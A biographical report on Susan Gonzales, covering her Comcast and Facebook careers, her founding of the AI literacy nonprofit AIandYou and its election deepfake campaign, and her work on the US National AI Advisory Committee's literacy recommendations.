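# Susan Gonzales: career in technology policy and founding of AIandYou

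## Who is Susan Gonzales, and what did she do at Comcast and Facebook?

Susan Gonzales is the founder and chief executive of AIandYou, a US nonprofit that teaches the public about artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Susan Gonzales*, a speaker biography from Conferences for Women, she launched it in 2019 after years in communications and government affairs at the cable company Comcast and in policy at Facebook. In April 2022 she joined the committee that advises the US president on AI. She came to that post through corporate outreach to Latino and low-income communities.

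Gonzales now promotes AI literacy, a basic understanding of what AI is, what benefits and risks it brings, and how it affects daily life. In *Why Susan Gonzales Wants You to Understand Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2023 episode of the podcast Latina to Latina, she compared going online to walking into a bakery, where customers see the pastries but never the recipes. In her comparison, the recipes are the algorithms behind a shopping suggestion, the instructions that tell the computer what to do.

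### First jobs

Gonzales told Latina to Latina that she was finishing business school in San Diego when a Latina she had met offered her a job in Washington. She did not name the woman or the employer, or give the year.

Comcast (2005) named her earliest known employers in a press release announcing her promotion. She had been a special assistant for public affairs in the federal Department of Health and Human Services and held public affairs jobs at Levi Strauss & Co. and at several technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area. Comcast did not give the dates or order of these jobs. Only the health department job was in Washington, so it is the most likely to be the job her mentor offered, but this is an inference.

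*Susan Gonzales*, a biography on the website of the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), credits her with more than 20 years at Fortune 500 companies before Facebook. Of those years, only the approximately eight at Comcast have firm dates, and at least one of her earlier jobs was in government.

### Comcast

Gonzales joined Comcast in 2003 as regional senior director of communications for Northern California. She was the company's spokesperson there, ran its public affairs and community outreach, and promoted its high-definition television, digital video recorders, video on demand and new regional sports channel.

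In October 2005 Comcast moved Gonzales from Sacramento to Washington as corporate senior director of government affairs. She joined the team that lobbied the federal government and took charge of the company's diversity initiatives in the capital, working with elected officials, community leaders and minority organisations. Kerry Knott, the vice president she reported to, cited her relationships with officials and community leaders as a reason for bringing her in. She later also became vice president of the Comcast Foundation, the company's charity.

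A voter drive that began in December 2007 shows how the parts fitted together. In Comcast's *Cable Industry Launches "Our Time To Vote"*, the company announced a year-long, non-partisan campaign to register and inform voters in minority communities, at an estimated cost of $5 million. Comcast, Time Warner, Cox and Bright House would carry four public service announcements with Black, Asian American and Hispanic entertainers, and viewers could turn to a website and a telephone hotline. The Comcast Foundation gave grants to five organisations that already did this work:

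- Asian Pacific Islander American Vote
- the Hispanic Federation
- LULAC
- the NAACP National Voter Fund
- the educational fund of the National Association of Latino Elected and Appointed Officials

Gonzales spoke for the company in the announcement. Michael Copps, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates cable companies, also praised the campaign there, as did the chairs of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses in Congress. A cable lobbyist would want their goodwill, which explains why a government affairs office was running the campaign, though it doesn't make the campaign a sham.

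### The 2008 convention in Spanish

Comcast was the official cable and video-on-demand provider for the Democratic National Convention, held in Denver from 25 to 28 August 2008. Next TV's *Comcast To Simulcast Democratic National Convention In Spanish* reported that the company planned to interpret the full proceedings live into Spanish from its Denver-area media centre and stream them on the convention's website. Comcast also planned to offer highlights and key speeches on its on-demand service, which was available to more than 16 million digital-cable subscribers.

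Gonzales described the work that summer in an interview, Next TV's *Q&A*. She said a team of four translators would handle all the events, for about eight hours a day. Viewers would get the speeches themselves instead of the reporter's selection they would get from news coverage of a convention. She argued that Latino voters needed to understand the parties' messages to decide how to vote, and to be motivated to vote at all.

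The web stream and cable menu would still not reach people without internet or cable. By Gonzales's account, an arrangement to reach them through Entravision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, came out of her conversations with its chief executive, Walter Ulloa. Comcast (2008) announced that the company would do the translating and that Entravision would receive up to eight hours of material a day for its television and radio stations and their websites. Entravision had 48 radio stations, and television stations in 20 of the country's 50 largest Hispanic markets. Comcast's Spanish-language portal, run with the internet company Terra, would also stream video.

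Gonzales told Next TV that this was the first time the Latino community would have access to a Democratic convention in Spanish. That claim is too broad, since her own comparison with news coverage implies that Spanish-language broadcasters had covered conventions before. In their *Fact Sheet* (2008), the organisers made the narrower claim that this would be the first complete Spanish simulcast, and they promised to cover all primetime activities. These statements all date from before the convention opened, and their only audience figure is Ulloa's forecast of hundreds of thousands of listeners and viewers.

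The voter drive entered a second phase in September. Comcast's *Cable Industry Launches Countdown to Youth Vote* described new announcements aimed at younger voters, featuring celebrities such as America Ferrera and Kristi Yamaguchi, and named Rock the Vote as a new partner. Gonzales had by then called the first phase quite successful at getting Latinos to learn about the election process, but she gave no count of registrations, so her claim is hard to assess.

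For the convention project, Gonzales had existing official material translated in full and arranged for it to air on radio stations that its intended audience already listened to. The voter drive used the same approach with civic organisations instead.

She also used Comcast's programmes to help people start their careers. Alicia Menendez, the host of *Latina to Latina* and a friend of Gonzales, was working for a nonprofit and wanted a career in media when they met. Menendez credits Gonzales with getting her on-camera work at Comcast's red-carpet events and then on *Comcast Newsmakers*, where she interviewed local leaders.

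### The Latino museum commission and the Caucus Institute

Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, appointed Gonzales to a commission studying whether Washington should have a national museum of Latino art, culture and history (Department of the Interior, *National Museum of the American Latino Commission Holds Inaugural Meeting*, 2009). A May 2008 law set up the commission, and the president and the party leaders in both houses of Congress chose its 23 members. They had two years from their first meeting, in September 2009, to produce a plan for the museum, a fundraising strategy and draft legislation.

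Gonzales wrote about that meeting in *A Night at the National Museum of the American Latino*, a post on Comcast's website. She had read an earlier commission's report while on holiday, and she warned her colleagues that they would face political hurdles in creating a museum. They elected her First Vice Chair, but the final report lists both her and the music producer Emilio Estefan Jr. as vice chairs, under the chairman, Henry R. Muñoz III.

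The commissioners visited ten places, from San Juan to San Francisco, to hear from the public, and delivered their report to President Obama and congressional leaders on 5 May 2011. In *To Illuminate the American Story for All* (2011), the National Museum of the American Latino Commission recommended that Congress create the museum within the Smithsonian Institution and build it on an open site facing the Capitol. The commissioners put the total cost at $600 million, with half to come from private donors over ten years and half from Congress. Because money was the obvious objection so soon after a recession, they proposed that the museum take no federal appropriation for its first six years. The report does not separate Gonzales's contribution from those of the other 22 members.

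Congress and the White House later approved a museum, but its site was still undecided after the commission ended. Friends of the American Latino Museum, a campaign group, was still pressing for a place on the National Mall in *More Than 100 Influential Latino Leaders Sign On to a Letter*, and its president cited the 2011 report in support.

In May 2011 the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, a nonprofit that runs leadership and education programmes for young Latinos, also named Gonzales vice chair of its executive board, with Comcast as her affiliation (CHCI, 2011). Congressman Charles A. Gonzalez chaired the board, which included other members of Congress, union officials and executives from AT&T, Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the seat was useful to a company lobbyist as well as to the institute. While she was at Comcast, she also joined the board of the similarly named Congressional Hispanic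 Leadership Institute.

### Facebook

Gonzales moved to Facebook in August 2011, three months after the museum report came out. *Facebook Hires and Departures*, in the trade publication Adweek, listed her role as external affairs in a single line that did not name her previous employer. Her name is common, but she listed Comcast, Facebook and AIandYou as her own jobs in a profile for TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics. Brookings' *Susan Gonzales* also links all three organisations, and the museum commission, to one person.

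She began in Facebook's Washington office. Adweek's *Facebook hires and departures*, a second undated item, reported her promotion to head of community engagement. The item must predate 2 July 2012, when a local television station was already using her new title. Community engagement here means a company's organised dealings with local residents, civic groups and minority organisations. The work took her to California, and she told TheBridge that the pace of Silicon Valley made her head spin after Washington. She thought regulators could learn from that speed, and that innovators too easily overlooked experience.

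The programme began after Facebook moved to a site in Menlo Park, on the peninsula south of San Francisco. All Turtles' podcast episode *Startup communication and outreach with Susan Gonzales* describes the area across the street as one of the lowest-income in California, and says Gonzales saw an opening for outreach and launched the programme herself. The nearest communities were Belle Haven, a neighbourhood of Menlo Park, and the small city of East Palo Alto, whose residents were mostly Black, Latino or Pacific Islander. KALW's *What Facebook's expansion means for East Palo Alto* puts median household income at about $50,000 in East Palo Alto and $112,000 in Menlo Park.

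In May 2012 the city council allowed Facebook to grow from 2,200 employees on the peninsula to 6,600. In return, NBC Bay Area reported, the company agreed to provide $15 million in fees and public benefits over 15 years, including an internship programme. Gonzales may well have seen the need for the programme and designed it, but it was also part of the agreement that let Facebook expand.

That internship, the Facebook Academy, opened on 2 July 2012, according to NBC Bay Area's *Facebook Academy Trains Students on Peninsula* (2012). It was a four-week pilot for ten high school students. The Foundation for College Education, an East Palo Alto nonprofit, found and screened the applicants, and a committee of Facebook staff and outside leaders picked the ten. A company shuttle collected them each morning from the Palo Alto library. Each intern had a mentor from the engineering team, and the mentors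 took them to lunch every day. Gonzales told NBC Bay Area that the aim was to show young people from underserved areas the technology "in their backyard". She believed no other technology company had done something like it so early in its growth.

The Academy stayed small for years. When NBC Bay Area covered it again about five years after the launch, the program lasted six weeks and had 18 graduates that summer, for a total of nearly 100. By then, interns worked in communications, policy, finance, operations or information technology and took a weekly coding class. Juan Salazar, a policy manager at Facebook, said the company had also started the program to build deep connections in Menlo Park. KQED reported that more than 150 students applied in its seventh year. By 2022, long after Gonzales had left, it was called the Meta Summer Academy and took 150 students. The Almanac (2022) found one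 former participant from Belle Haven working on the company's community engagement team. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a program that screens its applicants will tend to admit students who were already doing well.

Besides running the Academy, her office held job training events every quarter, fairs where employees could sign up to volunteer or tutor, and campus tours for students. A local fund also made grants to nonprofits in East Palo Alto and Menlo Park.

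Many residents, though, wanted help with housing. Ruben Abrica, a member of East Palo Alto's city council, told KALW that landlords were pushing tenants out of rent-controlled flats so they could rent the flats to Facebook's well-paid staff. Tameeka Bennett, who ran a local youth organisation, had moved to Oakland after 28 years in East Palo Alto because she could no longer afford to live in the county. Bennett also lost a seat on the city's planning commission because of the move.

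Gonzales acknowledged to KALW that residents worried about growth. She said the answer was to keep talking to them and be open about the company's plans, and she described the relationship as still "in the first inning". She gave no specifics on housing. Facebook had proposed building some on its own land, but when the story aired, nobody could say how much or whether people like Bennett could afford it.

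## How did she come to found AIandYou, and what has it done?

Gonzales probably left Facebook between 2016 and 2018, worked as a consultant, and launched AIandYou in 2019 while still consulting. According to a PowerToFly speaker biography, she left Facebook in 2019 to launch the nonprofit, but that is hard to reconcile with her start there in August 2011 and with descriptions of her from closer to the time.

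### When she left Facebook

The clues to the date do not agree:

- In her profile for TheBridge, Gonzales mentioned "my five years at Facebook". LULAC's *Susan Gonzales, CEO, AIandYou*, a biography for a September 2021 panel, has the same figure. Five years from August 2011 would end in 2016. If she meant only her time running community engagement, which began by mid-2012, it would end in about 2017.
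- The order of events she gave Latina to Latina in July 2023 points to about 2018.
- In a talk for Girl Geek X (2024), a network for women in technology, she said she had launched AIandYou when she left the company "about five years ago", which points to 2019.

The podcast episode from All Turtles, a studio that builds AI products, helps to establish the order of events. Its notes describe Gonzales as consulting for startups on strategic communications and link to her services as a communications coach, but do not mention AIandYou. The episode is undated but probably came out in the first half of 2019. It is number 51 in what was then a weekly series, and the notes to number 46 in the All Turtles episode list refer to help for government employees during "the shutdown", which must be the federal shutdown of winter 2018–19.

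TheBridge's profile, which appears to be slightly later, lists AIandYou as her current job, but in it she also says she is using her Facebook skills "as a consultant". She seems to have done both for a while.

Leaving in the first weeks of 2019 would also fit the All Turtles notes, but would mean she had spent more than seven years at Facebook, not five. "About five years ago" is a loose phrase from a live talk, and speaker biographies often leave out consulting work. The earlier departure is more likely, though the exact year is uncertain.

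Her account of why she left is more candid than the biographies. She told Latina to Latina that she quit because she was "over it", including the commute. In her performance reviews, people repeatedly said that her emails were too short or curt, or that she was too abrupt. She would make an effort to be charming, hear six months later that all was well, then slip back and get the same criticism. She never objected at the time. Years later she told a friend that she would never again say the words "my boss".

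### From accessibility to AI education

Her interest in AI began at Facebook in about 2015, going by the dates she gave Girl Geek X. She was working on policy questions with the company's accessibility team, which she remembers as one person. AI was making the platform usable for blind people, and she told Latina to Latina that this led her to think it might do as much for women, people of colour and other groups that new technology tended to reach late.

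Gonzales built AIandYou on the reasoning that people need a basic understanding of AI before they will adopt an AI tool. Her example was a small business owner who runs everything from a phone. An AI tool could probably help with the marketing, but the owner won't look for one without some idea of what AI is. This reasoning is plausible, although cost, lack of time and a poor experience with earlier software can also keep people away, and an explainer video does little about those.

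She also came to the subject through consulting on diversity. In TheBridge's profile, she argued that technology would keep producing unintended discrimination unless diverse people worked on it at every level, from coding to leadership. The All Turtles notes link to groups that support under-represented researchers: Black in AI, Latinx in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning.

People from all four then took part in an early AIandYou event in Washington, which TheBridge organised with AIandYou and Facebook. Gonzales was still able to work with Facebook, her former employer, whatever she felt about her reviews. The speakers included Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of engineering for applied machine learning, and Katherine Heller of Google Brain and Duke University. The conference roles listed beside the speakers' names suggest the event took place in 2019 or early 2020.

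### Money and materials

AIandYou is a 501(c)(3) charity based in the San Francisco Bay Area. A search found no tax filings for it, so there are no firm figures for its income or staff size.

The only published figure for AIandYou's funding comes from a hostile article, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Zuckerberg-Backed Nonprofit Launches Campaign On AI ‘Misinformation’ In 2024 Election*. It reported $125,000 in grants since 2020 from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, and cited the Initiative's grants database. The only other supporter listed on AIandYou's website was Amazon. MediaPost's *Zuckerberg-Backed Nonprofit Launches Voter Campaign On AI Misinformation* repeated the figure but took it from the Daily Caller, so it is not independent confirmation.

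If the figure is right, AIandYou was a small organisation with wealthy technology donors. Its listed backers are Amazon and the Facebook founder's philanthropy, which is awkward for a charity that explains the risks of AI to beginners, though it doesn't prove that the donors shaped what it taught.

Most of its work is free online material in English and Spanish: short videos, glossaries, answers to common questions and selected news. Gonzales also hosted the AIandYou podcast, which released episodes 4 to 13 between 23 March and 19 June 2022. In September 2024, episode 13 was still the latest listed. Guests included Heller and Hal Daumé III, who had both spoken at the Washington event. In other episodes, Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance discussed bias in mortgage lending, and Martha Laguna of Microsoft explained how companies trace online shoppers. Laguna recorded her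 interview once in English and once in Spanish.

PowerToFly's biography also says Gonzales has given "AI-101" training to thousands of people across the country, but it does not say where or when the training took place or how she counted the participants.

In a talk for Girl Geek X, she divided AI into predictive AI, which learns from people's behaviour to recommend things like a film or a pair of jeans, and generative AI, which produces text in response to typed requests. She urged listeners to try ChatGPT and warned that AI was starting to replace administrative assistants, paralegals and translators. Some of her practical advice has little to do with AI. On Latina to Latina, she recommended opening the cookie settings on every new website and refusing all but the strictly required cookies.

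Gonzales's simplified explanations are sometimes misleading. She told Girl Geek X that generative AI pulls from "essentially a virtual library of information". A language model on its own learns patterns from a great deal of text and uses them to compose something new, rather than retrieving documents, so it can be fluent and wrong. A beginner who pictures a library may trust the answers too much.

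### Who AIandYou is for

In 2021 AIandYou's stated audience was "communities of color", a phrase LULAC still used in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *AI and You* also uses the phrase and includes a second aim of highlighting the work of diverse AI leaders. The podcast served that aim, since many of its guests were researchers or executives from minority groups.

The phrase then became "marginalized communities" in a Brookings biography, which also listed cryptocurrency, NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) and the metaverse among AIandYou's subjects. Brookings published the biography after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. By October 2023 AIandYou was describing its work as AI education alone, so it seems to have taken up the other subjects only briefly, while they were popular.

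Gonzales told Girl Geek X that "marginalized" covered women, people of colour, LGBTQ people, disabled people and others, who together make up well over half the country.

In January 2025, AIandYou began describing its audience as "ordinary people" and changed its founding story to match. In an April 2024 press release, it had said Gonzales founded it after seeing a chasm between the AI world and marginalized communities. The new version was almost the same, but put the chasm between the AI world and ordinary people. AIandYou gave no reason for the change. Its material had by then spread to teachers, workers and small businesses, so the new wording describes the content better, but it is less accurate as history because the original purpose was narrower.

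### The 2024 election campaign

AIandYou's most ambitious project was a campaign to prepare voters for AI-made misinformation. Gonzales made the case for it in an August 2023 interview with Marketplace, *The dangers of AI in the 2024 elections*. She told voters to expect fake campaign videos, phone calls in a candidate's imitated voice and personalised fundraising letters written by AI. Her main concern was deepfakes, which are realistic but invented videos, images or recordings. She said that making one had once required coding skills, but now anyone could do it on a laptop at home.

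The interviewer, Lily Jamali, asked whether people were getting better at spotting fakes, for instance by counting the fingers in a photograph. Gonzales replied that the biggest problem was the lack of rules or penalties. She didn't expect any new ones in time for the election, so she said it would "come down to AI literacy".

AIandYou opened the campaign on 3 October 2023 and billed it as the nation's first public awareness campaign on AI and the 2024 election (*A multicultural campaign to educate voters about misinformation*, 2023). It started with a video, voter resources and a database of election news about AI. Fernandez's Politico article, *Nonprofit group plans ad campaign using AI misinfo to fight AI misinfo* (2023), reported much more ambitious plans. Gonzales wanted to raise $3 million, 24 times the Chan Zuckerberg grants, from apolitical groups and venture capitalists. José Villa,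 whose advertising agency Sensis was working on the campaign, described deepfake adverts. One might show President Biden saying something he had never said, with a message at the end saying the clip was fake. The campaign would also recruit people with small but loyal followings on social media.

The next stage was less daring. In March 2024, in AIandYou's *Nonprofit Partners with Top National Community Organizations* (2024), the campaign had a new name, "Behind the Headlines", and three partners:

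- LeanIn.Org, the women's organisation, on whose board Gonzales had served
- Voto Latino, which works with young Latino voters
- TelevisaUnivision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, which also supported the campaign along with the Latino Community Foundation

AIandYou did not say how much either supporter gave. The announcement did not mention a fake Biden. AIandYou's example of a fake made with AI was now a synthetic voiceover on its own explainer video, which Gonzales said had taken her about five minutes to make.

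AIandYou's campaign gave priority to women and young people of colour because they had strongly influenced recent elections, and it considered them ideal targets for misinformation as a result. The Daily Caller News Foundation objected that these groups vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. AIandYou called the campaign nonpartisan, and the video Gonzales showed at Girl Geek X favours no candidate. But AIandYou also promised in its launch announcement to teach people how to use AI tools "to get out the vote", and raising turnout in those groups would tend to help Democrats.

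Her reasoning was also a little loose. She had told Marketplace that the prime targets would be independent, undecided and new voters, because committed partisans rarely change sides. Some women and young people of colour belong to those groups, but a group whose high turnout can decide an election is not necessarily easy to persuade.

### How the warnings turned out

Gonzales could cite real cases. In July 2023, Never Back Down, a political action committee supporting Ron DeSantis, used AI to impersonate Donald Trump in an advert. In early 2024, a robocall imitating Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A fake image of Trump among Black supporters also spread online, and Gonzales said it had a million views before anyone labelled it.

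These cases show that fakes circulated, but nobody has shown that they changed the result in 2024. The flood she forecast for that year is easier to see in the next election cycle. In October 2023, Fernandez noted that campaigns were not yet using AI widely in their videos and images. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), AI-generated campaign adverts were "everywhere", and attack adverts placed candidates in invented scenes.

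Her complaint about weak rules has proved more accurate. It was too sweeping in 2023, when Google already required labels on political adverts made with AI, but three years later Axios still described such adverts as largely unregulated.

The advice is the weakest part. The campaign video tells viewers not to believe anything they see, read or hear until they have researched it, and not to rely on any one source, whether online, on television or in the press. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the election law scholar Nathaniel Persily worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about fakes fooling people. A voter who follows AIandYou's advice to the letter will also doubt genuine recordings, which helps politicians who want to deny them.

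The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that a synthetic advert can still affect viewers emotionally even when they recognise it as fake. That would have been a problem for the fake Biden advert, which was to end with a disclaimer.

Gonzales told Girl Geek X that she almost clicked on an Instagram advert in which Taylor Swift appeared to promote cookware. She stopped because she couldn't think why Swift would be doing it, and the next day she learned from the news that the advert was a deepfake. Her story suggests that it is better to ask whether a claim makes sense and wait for a reliable outlet to check it than to distrust everything.

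### Classrooms and older people

AIandYou's education programme grew out of a town hall called "AI in the Community", which Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, attended. Teachers there said they were worried about generative AI and wanted to learn more about it. AIandYou responded with videos, glossaries and answers to common questions for teachers and students, which it announced in *Breaking Barriers* (18 April 2024). The announcement didn't date the town hall. Gonzales had told Fernandez that she hoped to hold one in November 2023 on AI and the election, but it is unclear whether this was the same event.

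In the launch announcement, Alicia Aguirre, a professor at Cañada College in San Mateo, praised the bilingual content and said she would share it with colleagues and students. This was one teacher's endorsement, made before anyone could have known how the material worked in class.

The organisation's most recent programme with a firm launch date is AI and Seniors, which launched on 27 January 2025. AIandYou's *AI and Seniors simplifies complex AI concepts and explain practical applications* (2025) describes a two-part video series with a glossary and other resources. The videos cover keeping in touch with family, searching for jobs, and devices that monitor health and alert medical staff in an emergency. Gonzales also wanted older people to know about scams that use AI. AIandYou said nearly 90% of Americans over 50 own a smartphone and 60% are unsure about AI's impact, but named no source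 for either figure.

Later in 2025, Gonzales gave a PowerToFly talk, *Closing the AI Divide*, about who gets left behind when AI education falls short.

AIandYou announced these programmes without saying how many people it had reached, and no independent evaluation has been found. Even a short quiz before and after an AI-101 session would have shown whether participants had learned anything.

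## What did she do on the National AI Advisory Committee?

Gonzales was one of the 27 original members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), the president's panel of outside advisers on AI. She later co-chaired its working group on education and awareness, which proposed a national campaign to teach Americans the basics of AI. The government has since done some of what the group proposed, although there is no evidence that it took the ideas from the committee.

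### The committee and its members

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that President Trump vetoed. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate completed the veto override, according to the Social Security Administration's *The National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2021 Becomes Law* (2021).

The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the secretary of commerce to appoint the committee's members. They must advise on 13 subjects, including American competitiveness, job losses and legal rights. They must also report to the president and Congress at least once every three years, but they cannot make rules, award money or force an agency to respond.

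There were 487 nominations for the committee's first members (NAIAC, 2023). Those selected went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, disclosed their finances and certified that they were not registered lobbyists. The lobbying rule covered only current status, so Gonzales's years in Comcast's government affairs office did not disqualify her. Members serve without pay.

The Department of Commerce announced the 27 appointments on 14 April 2022, the date on *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which handles the committee's administration. Twelve members came from companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic, and seven from universities. The other eight came from nonprofits such as AIandYou, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and a software industry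 association. Miriam Vogel, head of the AI governance nonprofit EqualAI, chaired the committee. The department set three-year terms and said the secretary could allow members a second term.

### Her first year

Every member joined two working groups. Gonzales was in one on preparing workers for AI, chaired by Trooper Sanders of Benefits Data Trust, and another on US leadership and competitiveness, chaired by Yll Bajraktari, a former director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

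The committee's first report, in May 2023, proposed 24 actions. The workforce proposals included better federal data on the labour market, training for civil servants and easier immigration for AI specialists. The report did not propose a public literacy campaign. NAIAC presented the report as a consensus, so it is impossible to tell what Gonzales contributed.

In a personal statement for the committee's report, Gonzales called inclusivity one of the key themes the members had identified, though it was not among the report's four formal themes. She argued, mostly on practical grounds, that AI systems built with diverse knowledge and data work better for governments, businesses and the people who use them.

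Four of her colleagues, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, said in a joint statement that the committee should put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They also asked Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy. Gonzales did not sign the statement, and her own asked for no new laws. Three months later, she told Marketplace that the lack of rules was the biggest problem with deepfakes.

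### Co-chair for education and awareness

In the same report, the committee said it would reorganise its working groups for 2023–24. On its membership page, NAIAC (2025) listed Gonzales and Reggie Townsend, vice president of data ethics at the software company SAS, as co-chairs of Education/Awareness. The other members were Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell. Gonzales and Townsend had appeared together in April 2023 on a Brookings (2023) panel about the committee's work.

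She probably became co-chair between May 2023, when the report still showed the old groups in place, and that November, when the new group's main paper came out. The exact date is unknown.

From 20 to 27 June 2023, the committee held online briefings with leaders of marginalised communities. Speakers came from groups including Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Queer in AI, all three of which had taken part in AIandYou's early Washington event. They asked for multilingual teaching, local partners people already trusted, and help for people trying to find out whether an AI system had discriminated against them.

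Gonzales also voted on matters outside education. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record three votes on 22 February 2024 on proposals to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose more of their AI use. She approved the proposal to narrow an exemption for common commercial products as written, and approved the other two with edits. Nobody voted against any of them, so the votes show little about her own views.

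### The 2023 literacy recommendations

NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) uses "AI literacy" to mean the basic understanding that Gonzales promotes. It also cites a more demanding definition, under which a literate person can evaluate AI critically and work with it effectively. Basic understanding is easier to teach to a large public, but someone could have it and still miss a chatbot's mistakes. The paper does call for the campaign to teach specific skills as well as general awareness.

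The national campaign would give priority to students, workers, underrepresented communities and adults in the jobs AI was most likely to displace. These groups make up a large part of the population, so the list does little to set priorities. Local leaders would design programmes for their own communities. Because about 20% of American households had no internet at home, the campaign would include offline as well as online teaching.

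The drafters wanted to copy the Biden administration's digital equity campaign, an effort to give more people internet access and the skills to use it. Companies would voluntarily fund AI courses that did not promote their products. Federal agencies, including the Department of Commerce and the Small Business Administration, would reclassify existing grants so that nonprofits could spend them on AI literacy. A central website and app would list courses and resources.

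There would also be an AI Literacy Fund, modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for people and places that might otherwise go without. The comparison is weak because telecoms companies have to pay into the Universal Service Fund, while AI companies would pay into the literacy fund only if they chose to. Apparently for this reason, the proposal includes the alternative of asking Congress to raise the money.

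Gonzales had a stake in the idea because AIandYou was the kind of charity that could have received these grants and donations, although the drafters named no recipients. Someone who runs such a charity also knows what it needs.

To expand formal education in AI, the federal government would work with states to bring AI literacy into schools, colleges and universities, and with professional bodies, such as the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association, to add it to licensing and continuing education. Labour unions would demand AI training in contract negotiations. A president can encourage all this but cannot order most of it, because states, professions and unions make their own decisions.

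The recommendation on informal learning was for museums, public libraries, broadcasters and nonprofits to hold public sessions and run social media campaigns. Organisations for veterans, disabled people and underserved groups would help reach their own members. This recommendation was the closest to what AIandYou was already doing.

The drafters did not specify the campaign's cost or which agency should lead it. They also set no target for how many people should become literate, or by when.

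### The figures behind it

The strongest evidence for the focus on underrepresented communities comes from a Pew Research Center survey of how well Americans recognise AI in everyday life:

| Group | High awareness | Low awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 15% | 47% |
| Hispanic Americans | 23% | 39% |
| White Americans | 34% | 28% |
| Asian Americans | 40% | 21% |

Overall, only 30% of respondents could correctly identify common uses of AI. The drafters warned that without more public education, the country would develop an "AI divide" that would harm its workers and economy. They also cited another survey in which 73% of Americans wanted to know more about AI.

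The drafters' explanation of public worry is less convincing. They suggested that poor AI literacy might be one reason the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But concern grew while ChatGPT was making AI familiar to millions, so some people may worry more as they learn more about AI.

Some of the employment figures should also be read with care. The drafters wrote that 80% of the workforce "will have some tasks affected by language models", but their source, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, estimated how many workers could be affected. The drafters' figure of 51% for companies short of skilled AI staff came from SnapLogic, a software vendor.

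They cited a 2020 study by Guess and colleagues to support teaching people to spot falsehoods. It found that a media literacy lesson helped people in the United States and India tell mainstream news from false news. The study is better evidence than an opinion poll, but it tested lessons about news, not AI.

### Who wrote it, and was it official?

Gonzales's biographies list her as a co-author of the paper. The paper and the archive list in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) both date it to November 2023, though one biography wrongly gives 2024.

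Gonzales's credit as "co-author" is plausible but hard to confirm, because the paper has no individual byline, only a statement that committee members drafted it. In the February 2024 minutes, NAIAC credited the campaign recommendation to the Education/Awareness group, which Gonzales co-chaired. The minutes date the recommendation to the committee's first year, which must be a mistake. The drafters thanked Sterlina Smith and Kristi Boyd for research and support, and links in the paper contain Smith's SAS email address, so at least some of the help came from SAS, Townsend's company. Gonzales was probably one of several authors, and Townsend has an equal claim to authorship.

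It is also unclear whether the paper counts as a formal recommendation. It has "Recommendations" in its title, but a disclaimer at the end says it offers no formal recommendations and does not represent the views of the full committee. NIST nevertheless files it with the committee's recommendations rather than its "non-decisional" documents, as the committee did on its own website. The disclaimer was most likely left over from a draft.

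### The January 2025 draft report

In February 2024 the group planned to follow up with more detailed recommendations, based partly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's list, which runs to 21 January 2025, includes no later literacy recommendation. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

On 28 January the committee approved a draft report for the new administration, MeriTalk reported. It covered ten policy areas, including AI awareness and literacy. The committee wrote that it had aligned its advice with Trump's stated priorities, and it cited his first-term executive orders throughout. It also misdated its own founding law, telling Trump that he had signed it on 20 December 2019, more than a year before it passed over his veto. The committee may have confused it with the previous year's defence act, which Trump did sign on 20 December 2019.

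The main proposal was still a national campaign, but the argument for it had changed. In 2023 the main concern was that underrepresented communities knew less about AI and faced more harm from it. In 2025 it was that "lack of AI literacy and fear of AI" were holding back AI adoption. The 2025 proposal still mentioned women and underrepresented communities, as people a campaign could help prepare, so this was a change of emphasis.

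The definition of AI literacy also changed to include adopting AI as well as being familiar with it. Under that definition, a person who understands a tool well but decides not to use it counts as less literate than one who uses it. This suits a government that wants AI to spread, but it mixes education with promotion.

The practical proposals were simpler than before and no longer included the literacy fund or the plans for professional licences and union contracts. The committee suggested a White House summit on AI literacy, basic courses and certificates, and public websites and videos. Federal money for digital literacy could help pay for the training. Gonzales's group was responsible for the subject, but the draft does not identify who wrote each section.

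### What the government did next

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. It set up a White House task force and a national AI challenge for students and teachers. It also directed agencies to seek partnerships with companies and nonprofits to produce AI literacy materials for schools, and to prioritize AI training for teachers in some grants.

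In July 2025 the Department of Education issued guidance on how schools could spend existing federal grants on AI. In August the Department of Labor encouraged states to use existing federal workforce training funds for AI literacy, and in February 2026 it published a framework for what AI literacy training should cover.

These steps match the 2023 recommendations on formal education, on partnerships with industry and, loosely, on opening existing grants to AI literacy. None of them created a literacy fund or gave underrepresented communities the priority the drafters wanted. In May 2025 Trump announced that he was ending the digital equity grants, the programme the drafters had hoped to copy.

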